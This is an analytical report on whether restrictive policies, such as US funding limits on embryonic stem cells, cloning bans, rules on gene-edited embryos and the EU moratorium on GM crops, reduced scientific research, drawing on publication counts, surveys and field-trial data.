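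The citation counts and the keyword search also covered different kinds of paper. By the end of 2001, 442 American papers had cited the 16 core papers, but the keyword search found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide over a slightly longer period. Most of the citing papers must have been about something else, such as animal cells, or mentioned the discovery only in passing. Citations therefore measure how many people were building on the discovery in some way, while keywords measure how many were publishing on the cells themselves. According to Moon and Cho, Löser's group had already suggested this explanation. Americans seemed to fall behind when researchers counted papers that cited Thomson's 1998 article, but to hold their position when researchers counted papers that derived or used human lines.

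Keyword searches don't always produce reassuring results, however. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006), by Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick, also used a keyword search and found that the American share declined from 2001. Moon and Cho used the same search terms but filtered the results differently, and found that the American share rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 30% in 2002–2005. There were so few papers in the early years that the choice of filter can determine whether the share appears to rise or fall.

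How each group assigned papers to countries matters much less. Furman and colleagues got nearly the same estimates when they counted a paper as American if any of its authors worked in the United States, which is close to the rule Vakili and colleagues used.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found an early lag, and when Furman and colleagues compared the field with other stem cell research, they too found no shortfall in 2004–2007. The early contraction was probably real, though perhaps closer to a third than three-fifths. By the second half of the decade it was small or had disappeared.

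### Countries with stricter laws

Vakili and colleagues also classified other countries by their rules on embryonic stem cells, 34 as "flexible" and 10 as "constrained". The table gives relative shares calculated from their 1999–2010 figures, with other stem cell research as the comparison field.

| Country or group | Share of human embryonic stem cell papers | Share of other stem cell papers | Relative share |
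|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 1.17 |
| 34 flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 1.26 |
| 10 constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 0.39 |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 6% | 1.33 |
| China (flexible) | 6% | 11% | 0.55 |
| Germany (constrained) | 4% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Japan (constrained) | 4% | 9% | 0.44 |

A relative share of 0.39 means that the constrained countries produced about 60% less research on human embryonic stem cells than expected from their other stem cell research. The United States had no shortfall. On these figures, restrictive national laws reduced this research far more over the decade than the American funding restriction did.

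The label "constrained" covers very different rules, though. Vakili and colleagues write that such countries typically made research on the cells illegal, which is not true of Germany. A 1990 embryo protection law makes it a crime to derive a line there, but a 2002 law lets scientists with a permit import and study foreign lines derived before a cut-off date. In 2008, parliament moved that date from 1 January 2002 to 1 May 2007. German scientists with a permit could therefore use many of the same lines as American scientists with a federal grant.

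Unlike the American restrictions, the German law applied no matter who funded the research. American scientists could seek private money to work with newer lines, but German scientists could not legally use them at all. Until the 2008 reform, German scientists also feared prosecution for working with newer lines in a colleague's laboratory abroad. They nevertheless co-wrote papers on deriving lines because, as Moon and Cho found, they did that research with foreign partners.

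Japan is harder to place. Furman and colleagues count it among the permissive countries, as do Moon and Cho. Removing Japan from the constrained group hardly changes that group's relative share, which would be about 0.37. Moving it to the flexible group would lower that group's relative share from 1.26 to about 1.12. Each country keeps one label for the whole period, although some relaxed their rules. France, for instance, began to allow research on imported lines in 2004.

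China is the best reason for caution about the effect of these laws. Its rules were flexible, yet its relative share was only slightly higher than Germany's. Chinese scientists published so much on other stem cells that their relative share stayed low even as their embryonic research grew rapidly. German and Japanese scientists may also have preferred adult cells for reasons unrelated to the law. Nobody had human embryonic stem cells before 1998, so there is no earlier period from which to judge what each country would have done without restrictions. Public unease about embryos could have produced both the strict laws and the low interest in embryonic research.

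Even so, the shortfall among constrained countries is too large to dismiss, and American scientists' choice of collaborators supports the idea that law mattered. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in this field were 3.9 times as likely to work with partners in flexible countries as in constrained ones. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

### New lines and old ones

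If Bush's 2001 policy reduced any kind of research, it should have been the derivation of new lines. Derivation already received no federal money, but the policy took away most of the likely users of new lines. Under Clinton's guidelines, a laboratory could have derived a line with private money and shared it with colleagues who had NIH grants. After August 2001, those colleagues could study a new line only with non-federal money.

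Moon and Cho counted papers on derivation separately. Americans contributed to only five in 2002–2005, or 14% of the world's total by Moon and Cho's method of counting, compared with 30% for human embryonic stem cell research as a whole. At 30%, they would have contributed to about eleven. Meanwhile, China, South Korea and Britain all increased their shares. In 2006–2008 the American share of derivation papers recovered to 27%, with 30 papers.

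The drop in derivation is statistically significant, but it amounts to about six papers in four years, and there were only two American papers in the years before. Moon and Cho's search terms for derivation, which included "in vitro fertilization" and "clone cells", may also have missed relevant papers and included irrelevant ones. The evidence from collaborations is more convincing. Americans had foreign co-authors on 70% of their derivation papers between 1998 and 2008, but on only 37% of their papers about how the cells specialise and 23% of those on RNA interference. American scientists apparently went abroad, or at least found partners there, for the work that was hardest to fund at home.

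It is less clear how much the shortage of new lines held back other researchers. California set up a state agency partly to pay for research on lines that the NIH would not fund. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* examines 185 papers published between 2008 and 2011 that the agency helped fund. Of these, 171 used at least one line that had qualified for federal money under Bush, and 143 used only such lines. NIH grants also supported many of the projects, but 63 of the 75 papers without NIH money still used at least one of the old lines.

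Scientists prefer familiar materials because they can compare their results with earlier ones, so they might have stayed with the first few cell lines under any policy. In that case, the cut-off date hindered them less than they feared. But the policy may have made those lines the standard by giving scientists eight years to get used to them. The Californian papers are compatible with both explanations.

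### Did the scientists leave?

Politicians worried that scientists would emigrate. A famous example was Roger Pedersen, a stem cell biologist at UCSF who left for Britain in 2001. He had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy, and gave political uncertainty as a reason.

In the autumn of 2005 Levine surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes and received 365 usable replies. He sent similar questions to biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of those in the other fields. The difference was concentrated in states with restrictive laws. Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush* reported from the same research that stem cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely as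 other medical researchers to have had a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad.

A job offer does not show that a scientist moved, and many people who expect to change jobs never do. More laboratory heads chose the network of collaborators (37%) than state funding for stem cells (15%) as the most important reason for moving. China attracted some American scientists, but *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports that the country's appeal was largely limited to people of Chinese origin.

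The addresses on scientists' papers show no mass departure from the United States. Moves abroad by human embryonic stem cell researchers rose in 2003, but the rise was small enough to be chance and soon reversed. Moves to California show a clearer change. Among researchers who changed city, the proportion who went there increased from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, after the state had promised $3 billion for the field. It then fell back to about 7%, which was normal for life scientists. Researchers mostly found new funders or foreign co-authors, and only occasionally moved themselves.

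### Companies and cell therapies

The policy did not restrict how companies spent their own money, but firms depend on university research for ideas and staff. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, looked for an effect on companies developing cell therapies, treatments that put living cells into patients. American companies started 26 such projects in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while companies elsewhere increased theirs from 5 to 24. By 2006, American companies were again starting more projects than companies elsewhere.

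Projects that American companies started in 2001–2003 also failed more often than foreign ones (92% compared with 85%), whereas before 2001 the American failure rate had been slightly lower. Huang and Jong conclude that the funding restriction weakened American companies for a few years and that the damage spread beyond embryonic cells.

The evidence does not support a claim this strong. The data cover every kind of cell therapy, and most of these projects probably used adult cells, for which federal money was plentiful. Doctors did not treat the first patient in a trial of an embryonic stem cell therapy until 2010. The difference in failure rates comes from 52 American projects and 27 foreign ones, so about four more American successes would have removed it. The dot-com bust was also making it hard for young companies to raise money, and comparing American firms with foreign ones does not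 correct for that if the bust hurt American investors more.

Even so, some investors may have avoided anything called a stem cell. Finding out would require separate data on embryonic and adult projects from the same companies.

### States as replacement funders

In November 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, to be spent over ten years. New Jersey, Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland set up smaller programmes. By 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, states were providing $250 million a year for human embryonic stem cell research, several times what the NIH spent on it.

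State money arrived too late to have started the American recovery. New Jersey awarded the first state grants, worth $5 million, in December 2005. Opponents' lawsuits delayed California's programme, which awarded its first grants, worth $12.1 million, in April 2006. The shortfall that Furman and colleagues measured had already begun to shrink in 2004. Private donors and foreign partners are better explanations for the first part of the recovery, and state money is a better explanation only for the later part.

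State money had a clearer effect on where the research took place. Output grew at similar rates in all states until about 2007, then rose steeply in the states that had begun funding in 2005–2006 and declined in those that never did. California accounted for 30% of American papers in the field and Massachusetts for 12%. Both were already strong in biology, which is partly why they had funding programmes, but that strength does not explain why the gap opened when it did.

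Other states made research harder. Louisiana and South Dakota restricted research on embryos, so scientists could not derive new lines there even with private money. A vaguer Pennsylvania law made it a crime to experiment on an "unborn child" except as treatment. It dated from 1989, nine years before Thomson derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines. Levine thought it might bar scientists from deriving lines, but nobody could be sure, and a cautious university lawyer might have advised against trying.

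Even people who benefited from state money saw it as second best. Carl Gulbrandsen, whose institute distributed Thomson's cells, told *Follow the Money* in 2005 that funding the field state by state was "a very poor public policy". He expected California's offers to force everyone else to pay more to keep their scientists. Levine (2007) argued that the limits had also cut the NIH off from the leading edge of the field and weakened its influence over how scientists did the research.

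### The 2010 injunction and the rules in 2026

In March 2009 President Obama lifted the 2001 restriction. The NIH could now fund research on newer lines, if they came from embryos left over from fertility treatment and the donors had agreed. Congress kept its rider, so deriving a line still required nonfederal money.

Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the funding. On 23 August 2010 a federal judge in Washington, Royce Lamberth, granted them a preliminary injunction. He read the rider as forbidding federal money for any research that depended on destroying an embryo, even if someone else had destroyed it years earlier. That reading would have barred funding for the research Bush had allowed as well as the research Obama had added. The NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments on embryonic stem cells and suspended its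 review of new grants.

An appeals court suspended the injunction 17 days later and overturned it in April 2011. The case continued until January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. For more than two years, a scientist planning a five-year project could not know whether its funding would remain legal. Some may have chosen other subjects, but the major publication counts end too early to show it, in 2007 for Furman and colleagues and 2010 for Vakili and colleagues. By then scientists could also avoid the problem by reprogramming adult cells to behave like embryonic ones, so a later fall in embryonic research would be hard to blame on the court.

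The 2009 arrangement was still in place at the beginning of 2026. Scientists could use federal money to study any line on the NIH's approved list, regardless of when it was derived, but not to derive new lines. Congress has renewed the rider that prohibits funding for derivation every year since 1996.

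## Did bans end research on human cloning?

Congress's rider also bars scientists from using federal money to clone human embryos for research, and many countries have made human cloning a crime. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But scientists kept trying to clone human embryos. In 2013 they derived stem cells from cloned embryos, and a few laboratories have continued the work. Bans limited where scientists could do this research, but a shortage of human eggs and an easier way of making much the same cells probably did more to keep the field small.

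### How nuclear transfer works

The usual cloning technique is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, and with it almost all the egg's DNA, then fuses the egg with a body cell from the animal to be copied. This gives the egg a full set of that animal's genes. A jolt of electricity makes the egg start dividing as though a sperm had fertilised it.

The most difficult step happens inside the egg. A skin cell uses only some of its genes, and substances in the egg have to reset the cell's genes to the pattern of a new embryo. This often goes wrong, and the embryo stops growing. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely writes in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep failed about 250 times first. Dolly was born in July 1996, and the news broke the following February.

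If a cloned embryo survives for five or six days, scientists can use it in two ways. Reproductive cloning means placing it in a womb to produce a child. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, means extracting its stem cells. These carry the DNA of the person who supplied the body cell, so doctors hoped to use them to grow tissue that the person's immune system would not reject.

Research cloning and reproductive cloning use the same procedure until the embryo is either studied or implanted, which makes it hard to write a law against one and not the other. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that for people who believe life begins at fertilisation, research cloning is reproductive too. This disagreement blocked both an American law and a United Nations treaty.

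### Bans after Dolly

Germany outlawed both reproductive and research cloning in 1990, before anyone could clone a mammal from an adult cell. After Dolly, many other countries passed laws, but the laws differed. Britain allowed research cloning under regulation but made reproductive cloning punishable by up to ten years in prison (Center for Public Integrity, *A human rights issue*, 2004). France and Italy banned both. Pattinson and Caulfield's *Variations and voids* (2004) compared 30 countries and found no two with identical rules. Seven had no national legislation on cloning, though India, for example, had guidelines that rejected reproductive cloning.

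Some countries later relaxed their rules. In 2006 Australia kept its ban on reproductive cloning but began to license research cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*.

Estimates of the number of bans vary. In the early 2000s, the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cited UNESCO as saying that fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning. In *Human Cloning Policies*, the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against cloning and inherited genetic changes, reports about 46 countries with formal bans on human cloning. That figure is undated and probably old, so the present number may be higher. Greely wrote in 2020 that many countries had never banned human cloning.

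The United States is one of them, at least at the federal level. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that argues for a ban, recounts how the bills failed. The House voted 265 to 162 to outlaw all human cloning in 2001 and passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A bill from other members of Congress to ban only reproductive cloning lost in the House in 2007, 204 to 213.

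American restrictions came from federal agencies, funding rules and state laws. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration wrote that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Federal money was unavailable for creating cloned embryos. When President Obama relaxed the stem cell policy in 2009, the National Institutes of Health also excluded cell lines from cloned embryos from funding, though none yet existed. By about 2013, seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only reproductive cloning. More than half the states had no cloning law.

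In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning, while those that wanted to pursue research cloning would not accept a complete ban. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which leaves each government to decide what that covers. Britain and South Korea, which both allowed research cloning, voted against it.

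A UNESCO committee reconsidered a treaty in 2008 and dropped the idea in 2011 without a decision. The Council of Europe has a binding protocol, but Langlois found that only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it.

### Hwang's fraud and the first real cell lines

For years after Dolly, cloned human embryos divided a few times and died. In 2004 Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist, reported in *Science* that his team had derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2005 he reported 11 cell lines from 185 eggs, or about 17 eggs per line, which was efficient enough to make treatments for individual patients seem possible. By that December, investigators had exposed the work as a fraud. According to The New Atlantis, women had also been coerced into donating eggs for the project.

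Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon worked mainly on monkeys. Starting soon after Dolly, the group used more than 15,000 monkey eggs, and in 2007 it reported stem cells from cloned monkey embryos. The NIH would not fund the cloning of human embryos, but it had no such rule for other primates. Between 1991 and 2004, it made more than three dozen grants for cloning-related research on them. The New Atlantis argues that the monkey research laid the foundation for human cloning.

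In 2013 Mitalipov's group reported the first stem cell lines from cloned human embryos, helped by adding caffeine to the liquid around the cells. A year later the group made such lines using cells from adults, and other laboratories quickly repeated the work.

Research also continued in South Korea after Hwang. In *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* (2020), Lee, Lee and colleagues made stem cells by nuclear transfer from frozen human eggs and frozen umbilical cord blood. They chose blood with a simple tissue type so that the cells would match more patients. South Korean law still bans human cloning and limits what scientists may do with cloned embryos (*What counts as an embryo?*, 2026).

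Scientists elsewhere have been improving the technique in animals. In 2025, *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* reported stem cells from cloned embryos of marmosets, which are small monkeys. The researchers injected the eggs with RNA for an enzyme that helps reset the genes of the transferred nucleus. Even so, only 14.5% of the embryos developed far enough for scientists to extract stem cells.

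Another project uses nuclear transfer to make eggs. Researchers put a body cell's nucleus into an emptied mouse egg and fertilise it. The nucleus has two sets of chromosomes and an egg should contribute only one, so they hope that the egg discards one set. *In vitro gametogenesis* (2024) reports that 3 of 81 transferred embryos became live mice in the best case, and none of 118 in the worst. In humans this would produce a child with two genetic parents, not a clone. But Langlois notes that most cloning laws refer to nuclear transfer specifically, so some might cover it.

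### Why the 2013 success did not start a boom

Seven years after Mitalipov's success, the review *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2020) described "several laboratories worldwide" making human stem cells this way. The field is too small for counts of papers to mean much, but the dates of the main events make some explanations more likely than others.

The history of human cloning research does not suggest that bans stopped it. Britain explicitly allowed research cloning from 2001, yet the first success came twelve years later in Oregon, which had no law on cloning. Scientists in both places were free to try, but they failed for years because cloned human embryos kept dying. Technical difficulty is therefore a good explanation for the wait before 2013, but a weaker one for the lack of a boom afterwards, when other laboratories could copy a method that worked.

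The supply of eggs limited the field throughout. Each attempt uses up a human egg, and collecting eggs requires hormone injections and a minor operation. Mitalipov could practise on 15,000 monkey eggs, but nobody could have collected that many from women for an experiment.

The law made the shortage of eggs worse. American fertility clinics typically paid women about $5,000 for each round of egg collection, but California and Massachusetts banned such payments for research eggs. Mitalipov's group had paid its donors, so publicly funded laboratories in California could not use its cell lines, even though research cloning was legal there and the state's stem cell programme covered it.

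The effect of Hwang's fraud is harder to assess. For almost two years his rivals may have thought he had beaten them, and afterwards they had to persuade funders that the method could work at all. The fraud did not end the research, since Mitalipov carried on and Korean scientists later returned to it. We also cannot use dates to separate the fraud's effect from that of the substitute technique, which appeared the following year.

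In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells very like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 his group and James Thomson's did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, can carry a patient's own DNA, as cells from a cloned embryo would, but making them requires no eggs or embryos. By the time Mitalipov succeeded in 2013, scientists had been using iPS cells for six years and had much less reason to clone an embryo. This is the best explanation for why no boom followed.

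Restrictions may still have contributed to the development of iPS cells. *Plasticity of Cells and Ex Vivo Production of Red Blood Cells* (2011) attributes the search for alternatives to the scarcity of human eggs and the ethical objections to using them. Japan had banned human cloning in 2000 and allowed research on human embryonic stem cells only under restrictions. The Japanese government then strongly supported iPS cells, according to *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* (2023). But biologists also wanted to know how an egg resets a nucleus, and someone would probably have tried Yamanaka's experiment even without laws on embryos.

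### Why has nobody cloned a child?

Several people promised to clone a child in the years after Dolly. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, announced pregnancies but never a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone humans, set up an organisation called Clonaid with a laboratory in West Virginia. The FDA stopped the work there, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent tests, and few people believed it. Clonaid is a clear case of relocation, but it was probably not a working research project.

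These announcements had stopped by the time cloning a person became more plausible. Scientists have known how to clone human embryos since 2013. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer, with two live births from about 80 embryos. Yet Greely knew of nobody since 2013 who had tried to clone a child or even announced a plan to. The laws had hardly changed since the early 2000s, so new bans cannot explain this, and Greely calls it a mystery. Lin (2026) says in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that nobody has yet succeeded in cloning a person.

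Safety is part of the answer. Robert Lanza, whose company announced early cloned human embryos in 2001, told Scientific American that about a quarter of cloned animals had obvious problems. Weak demand probably matters too. Greely explained in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that a clone would be more like a much younger identical twin than a copy. Cloning therefore cannot bring back a dead child, but he doubts that the public understands this and thinks some grieving parents and rich eccentrics would still want a clone.

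The bans may have worked less visibly, by deterring people with the necessary skills. An embryologist with a good job had a lot to lose by attempting an illegal cloned pregnancy, while the Raëlians had little. This effect would be hard to prove, since embryologists might well have refused on safety grounds alone.

### Fertility research without federal money

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a case in which the government withheld money from something that many people wanted. The disappearance of the Ethics Advisory Board in 1980 blocked federal funding for IVF research, some of which the board had judged acceptable. Cook-Deegan recounts that the health department never adopted the board's recommendations, and that its budget went to a new presidential commission on bioethics, which did not review individual projects. In the late 1980s Otis Bowen, the health secretary, intended to create a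 new board but left office just before he could sign the papers.

In 1993, Congress made it possible again for the federal government to fund embryo research. The NIH asked a panel for guidance, and in December 1994 President Clinton accepted only part of its advice, ruling out federal funding for creating embryos for research. Within about a year, Congress imposed the rider that still applies.

Meanwhile, IVF became an ordinary medical service, and patients' fees helped fund the research. Cook-Deegan stresses that the government could no longer monitor the work, let alone control it. Research cloning also lost federal money, but it had no patients' fees to make up the difference because nobody had a treatment to sell.

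The mitochondrial technique proposed in 1995 has followed a course more like IVF's. Like cloning, it involves moving a nucleus into another woman's egg, and the United States now prohibits its use in patients. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society highlighted an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that "three-person IVF" had nevertheless become a routine offering.

### Edited embryos after He Jiankui

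Scientists can also change an embryo's genes instead of copying someone else's. In November 2018 it became public that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos and that two babies had been born; a third was born later. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Greely thought the sentence might deter ambitious young scientists, or at least make them more careful about where they worked.

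Many countries already prohibited heritable genome editing, or making genetic changes that a child could pass on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant laws or guidelines, 75 of which prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Far fewer countries had rules about editing embryos only in the laboratory; 23 prohibited it and 11 explicitly permitted it.

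Some scientists also wanted a worldwide pause. In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on gene-edited babies and suggested it might last five years. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two allied organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. These appeals are not binding, and neither was the letter Berg's group wrote in 1974.

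Laboratory research has continued. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. In *Medicine's Megan Allyse discusses ethics of embryo-editing research* (Case Western Reserve University, 2026), the bioethicist Megan Allyse questioned how the study had passed the usual ethical reviews.

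There is some evidence that scientists are holding back what they say publicly. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2026, a journalist describes hearing from scientists who secretly favour a more liberal approach but, with He Jiankui's punishment in mind, are mostly too timid to say so. This is one journalist's impression, and it does not show that anyone dropped a lawful experiment.

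Entrepreneurs have been more open about their intentions. In August 2025 Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it would try to produce gene-edited babies, which American rules prohibited. The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what Tie described as a conflict between its founders. Undark (2026) names two other start-ups with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive.

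Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that she hoped to get around the federal prohibitions with state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that by September the company was testing its technique on cells in New York.

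Nobody has announced a comparable company for cloning children. The law is unlikely to be the reason, because governments appear to prohibit edited babies at least as widely as cloned ones. CRISPR is easier to use than nuclear transfer, which probably explains some of the difference. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease are also obvious customers for editing, although most can already avoid passing it on by having IVF embryos tested.

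## What did EU rules do to research on genetically modified crops?

EU rules reduced research on genetically modified crops mainly by closing the market for new ones. Research, including field trials, remained legal, but member states stopped approving new genetically modified crops for sale from 1998 to 2004. By 2001, researchers were proposing only about a quarter as many field trials as before. The moratorium ended in 2004, but the number of trials never returned to its old level, and some countries now have none. National politics and public hostility caused much of the later damage to research.

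### Separate permissions for testing and selling

Most genetically modified (GM) crops are transgenic, meaning they carry a gene from a species they could not breed with. Bt maize, for example, has a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. Developing a crop like this takes 8–12 years, according to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004). Scientists insert the gene in a laboratory, then plant small outdoor trials to check that the gene is stable, compare the crop with ordinary varieties and look for risks to health and the environment. Developers need the results of these trials before they can apply to sell the crop.

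A researcher needs permission for a field trial only from the country where the plants will grow. That country sends a summary to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which keeps a database of these summaries.

A GM crop needs EU-wide approval before anyone can sell it or farmers can grow it. *EU Regulation of New Plant Breeding Technologies* (Wesseler and Purnhagen, 2020) describes the procedure. The applicant submits the crop through one member state, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks. The Commission then proposes a decision to a committee of all the member states, which needs a qualified majority, weighted by population, to accept or reject it. If the committee reaches no such majority, an appeal committee votes under the same rule. If the appeal committee doesn't reach one either, the Commission decides alone. Between 2001 and 2020, neither committee reached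 a qualified majority for or against a GM crop, so the Commission made every decision itself.

By 2020 the EU had approved only three GM crops for cultivation: two types of maize and a potato. Farmers still grew one of the maize types, but the other had performed poorly. The potato's developer waited more than 15 years for approval, then withdrew the crop because of public resistance and regulatory problems.

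### How the moratorium began

The EU authorised no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999, environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to block any approval. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001. Some accounts date this de facto moratorium from 1998, when approvals stopped, and others from the ministers' announcement.

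The stricter rules took effect slowly. A new directive on releasing GM organisms came into force in October 2002, but 12 of the 15 member states missed the deadline for putting it into national law, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Rules on labelling and tracing followed in 2003, and the moratorium ended in 2004. For about five years, companies had to plan trials without knowing what the rules they knew were coming would require.

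### The fall in field trials

Lheureux and Menrad counted the GM plant trials that researchers had notified to national authorities. They found 61 notifications in 2001, 76% fewer than in 1998, which implies about 254 in 1998. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, a later review that used the same database, gives a peak of 264 in 1997 and a low of 56 in 2002. Another figure that circulated for 2001, 88, is higher because it included GM organisms other than plants.

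Trials of GM crops fell sharply in Europe around 2000 but not in the United States, so interest in the crops had not collapsed everywhere. American regulators recorded 1,141 trials in 2002, the most in any year up to 2007, and averaged about 960 a year from 2001 to 2007. Only the trends can be compared, not the number of trials, because American rules required a new notification every year, while a European notification could cover several years.

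European notifications covered 2.6 years on average, so many trials notified in 1998 were still running in 2000. The number of trials under way therefore probably fell more slowly than the number of new notifications.

Some of the decline might have happened without the moratorium. Trials of plants with altered starch, oils or other qualities had been declining in Europe since 1995 and also declined in the United States, which suggests technical or commercial problems. But such traits made up only 18% of those tested in Europe from 1991 to 2001, too few to explain a fall of three-quarters.

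After the moratorium ended, notifications rose to 111 in 2007, but 31 of them came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, mainly Romania and Hungary. The 15 older members had about 80, less than a third of their 1997 total.

The kind of research had also changed, and the recovery came mostly from large companies testing maize. Maize accounted for 26% of notifications in the 1990s and 57% from 2001 to 2007, while oilseed rape fell from 21% to 3% and sugar beet from 16% to 1%. Universities and public institutes submitted about half of all notifications early in the decade but only 15% in 2007. Between 2003 and 2007, the total doubled and large companies' notifications rose from about 20 to almost 90, while those from universities and public institutes fell from roughly 28 to 17.

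The Commission's reviewers suggest that public researchers withdrew because trials had become expensive, opponents had destroyed many of them, and genetic modification was no longer such a novel subject. Of these reasons, only the expense has much to do with regulation.

The recovery did not last. In 2025 national authorities approved 27 trials in six countries, about a tenth of the 1997 figure. The 2025 count comes from *Focus on Contamination Risks* by VLOG, a German association of food businesses that sell products made without genetic modification. VLOG has a commercial interest in the subject, but it took the count from the EU's public register. An approved trial does not have to go ahead, so researchers may have planted fewer than 27.

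### Legal uncertainty, public opinion and the market

The moratorium blocked sales but not trials, so the missing trials fit the definition of a chilling effect. The Commission paid for a survey to find out why researchers had stopped running them. The Fraunhofer Institute in Karlsruhe, Hohenheim University and a Commission research centre in Seville sent questionnaires to companies, universities and public institutes across the EU and interviewed some of them between February and April 2002.

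Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), which reproduces the Commission's press release, reports that 39% of all respondents had cancelled research projects on GM organisms in the previous four years. The figure was 61% among private firms, so it must have been below 39% among universities and public institutes. One would expect this difference if the main problem was the market, since universities do not need to sell their plants.

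The survey covered only European research on GM organisms, so it cannot show how many projects would have ended anyway. Companies routinely drop disappointing projects, but this is unlikely to explain all the cancellations, given how steeply trials fell at the same time.

The main reasons respondents gave for cancelling projects were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance of GM products and an uncertain future market. According to CORDIS, about 22% named legal uncertainty as the main reason, and the researchers concluded that it was the main cause of the decline. The figure could mean 22% of everyone surveyed, in which case legal uncertainty was the main reason for more than half of those who cancelled projects, or 22% of those who cancelled, in which case most of them had another main reason.

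These causes are also hard to separate because each affected the others. Ministers blocked approvals partly because voters disliked the crops, and the market was uncertain partly because ministers were blocking approvals.

The timing is some evidence for the legal explanation. According to the Commission's opinion polls, support for GM crops fell between 1996 and 1999 in every member state except Spain and Austria. It then stabilised in France and Germany and rose everywhere else except Italy. Trials were still increasing in 1997, while support was falling, and later fell until 2002, while support was recovering in most countries. Public opinion may have affected research after a delay, but it does not explain this pattern well by itself.

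Differences between countries suggest the opposite, since the same EU law applied to all of them. The table's figures come from Lheureux and Menrad for the first period and from the Commission's review for the second.

| Country | Notifications, October 1991 to early 2002 | Notifications, October 2002 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Over 500 (about 50 a year) | 73 (about 14 a year) |
| Italy | 272 (about 26 a year) | 6 (about 1 a year) |
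| United Kingdom | 209 (about 20 a year) | 6 (about 1 a year) |
| Spain | 180 (about 17 a year) | 162 (about 31 a year) |

Trials almost disappeared in Italy and Britain but apparently increased in Spain. Spain requires a new notification every year, which may inflate its total. But Spain still came first when the Commission's reviewers multiplied sites by years, with about 3,300 site-years from 2002 to 2007, compared with 1,700 in France, 23 in Britain and 20 in Italy.

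Spain, by contrast, had a working market. Its farmers were already growing 25,000 hectares of Bt maize, which the EU had approved before the moratorium. Spain was also one of only four member states where the public supported GM food, so a company could test a new maize there with some hope of selling it. The moratorium probably explains why trials fell across Europe around 2000, but national differences in demand and politics explain much of what happened next.

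### Did laboratory research fall too?

Permit records do not cover work in laboratories and greenhouses, so the evidence on it is thinner.

The best evidence that laboratory work declined less than field trials comes from plants that produce medicines, such as antibodies. These made up 11% of GM plant projects at the laboratory stage in Europe, but only 16 of the 1,687 field trials that researchers notified from 1991 to 2001. This research was new, so few of the plants may have been ready to test outdoors. Yet over roughly the same period, American regulators issued 198 permits for 315 trials of such plants, most of which took place after 1999. European scientists were apparently starting similar research but seldom testing the plants outdoors.

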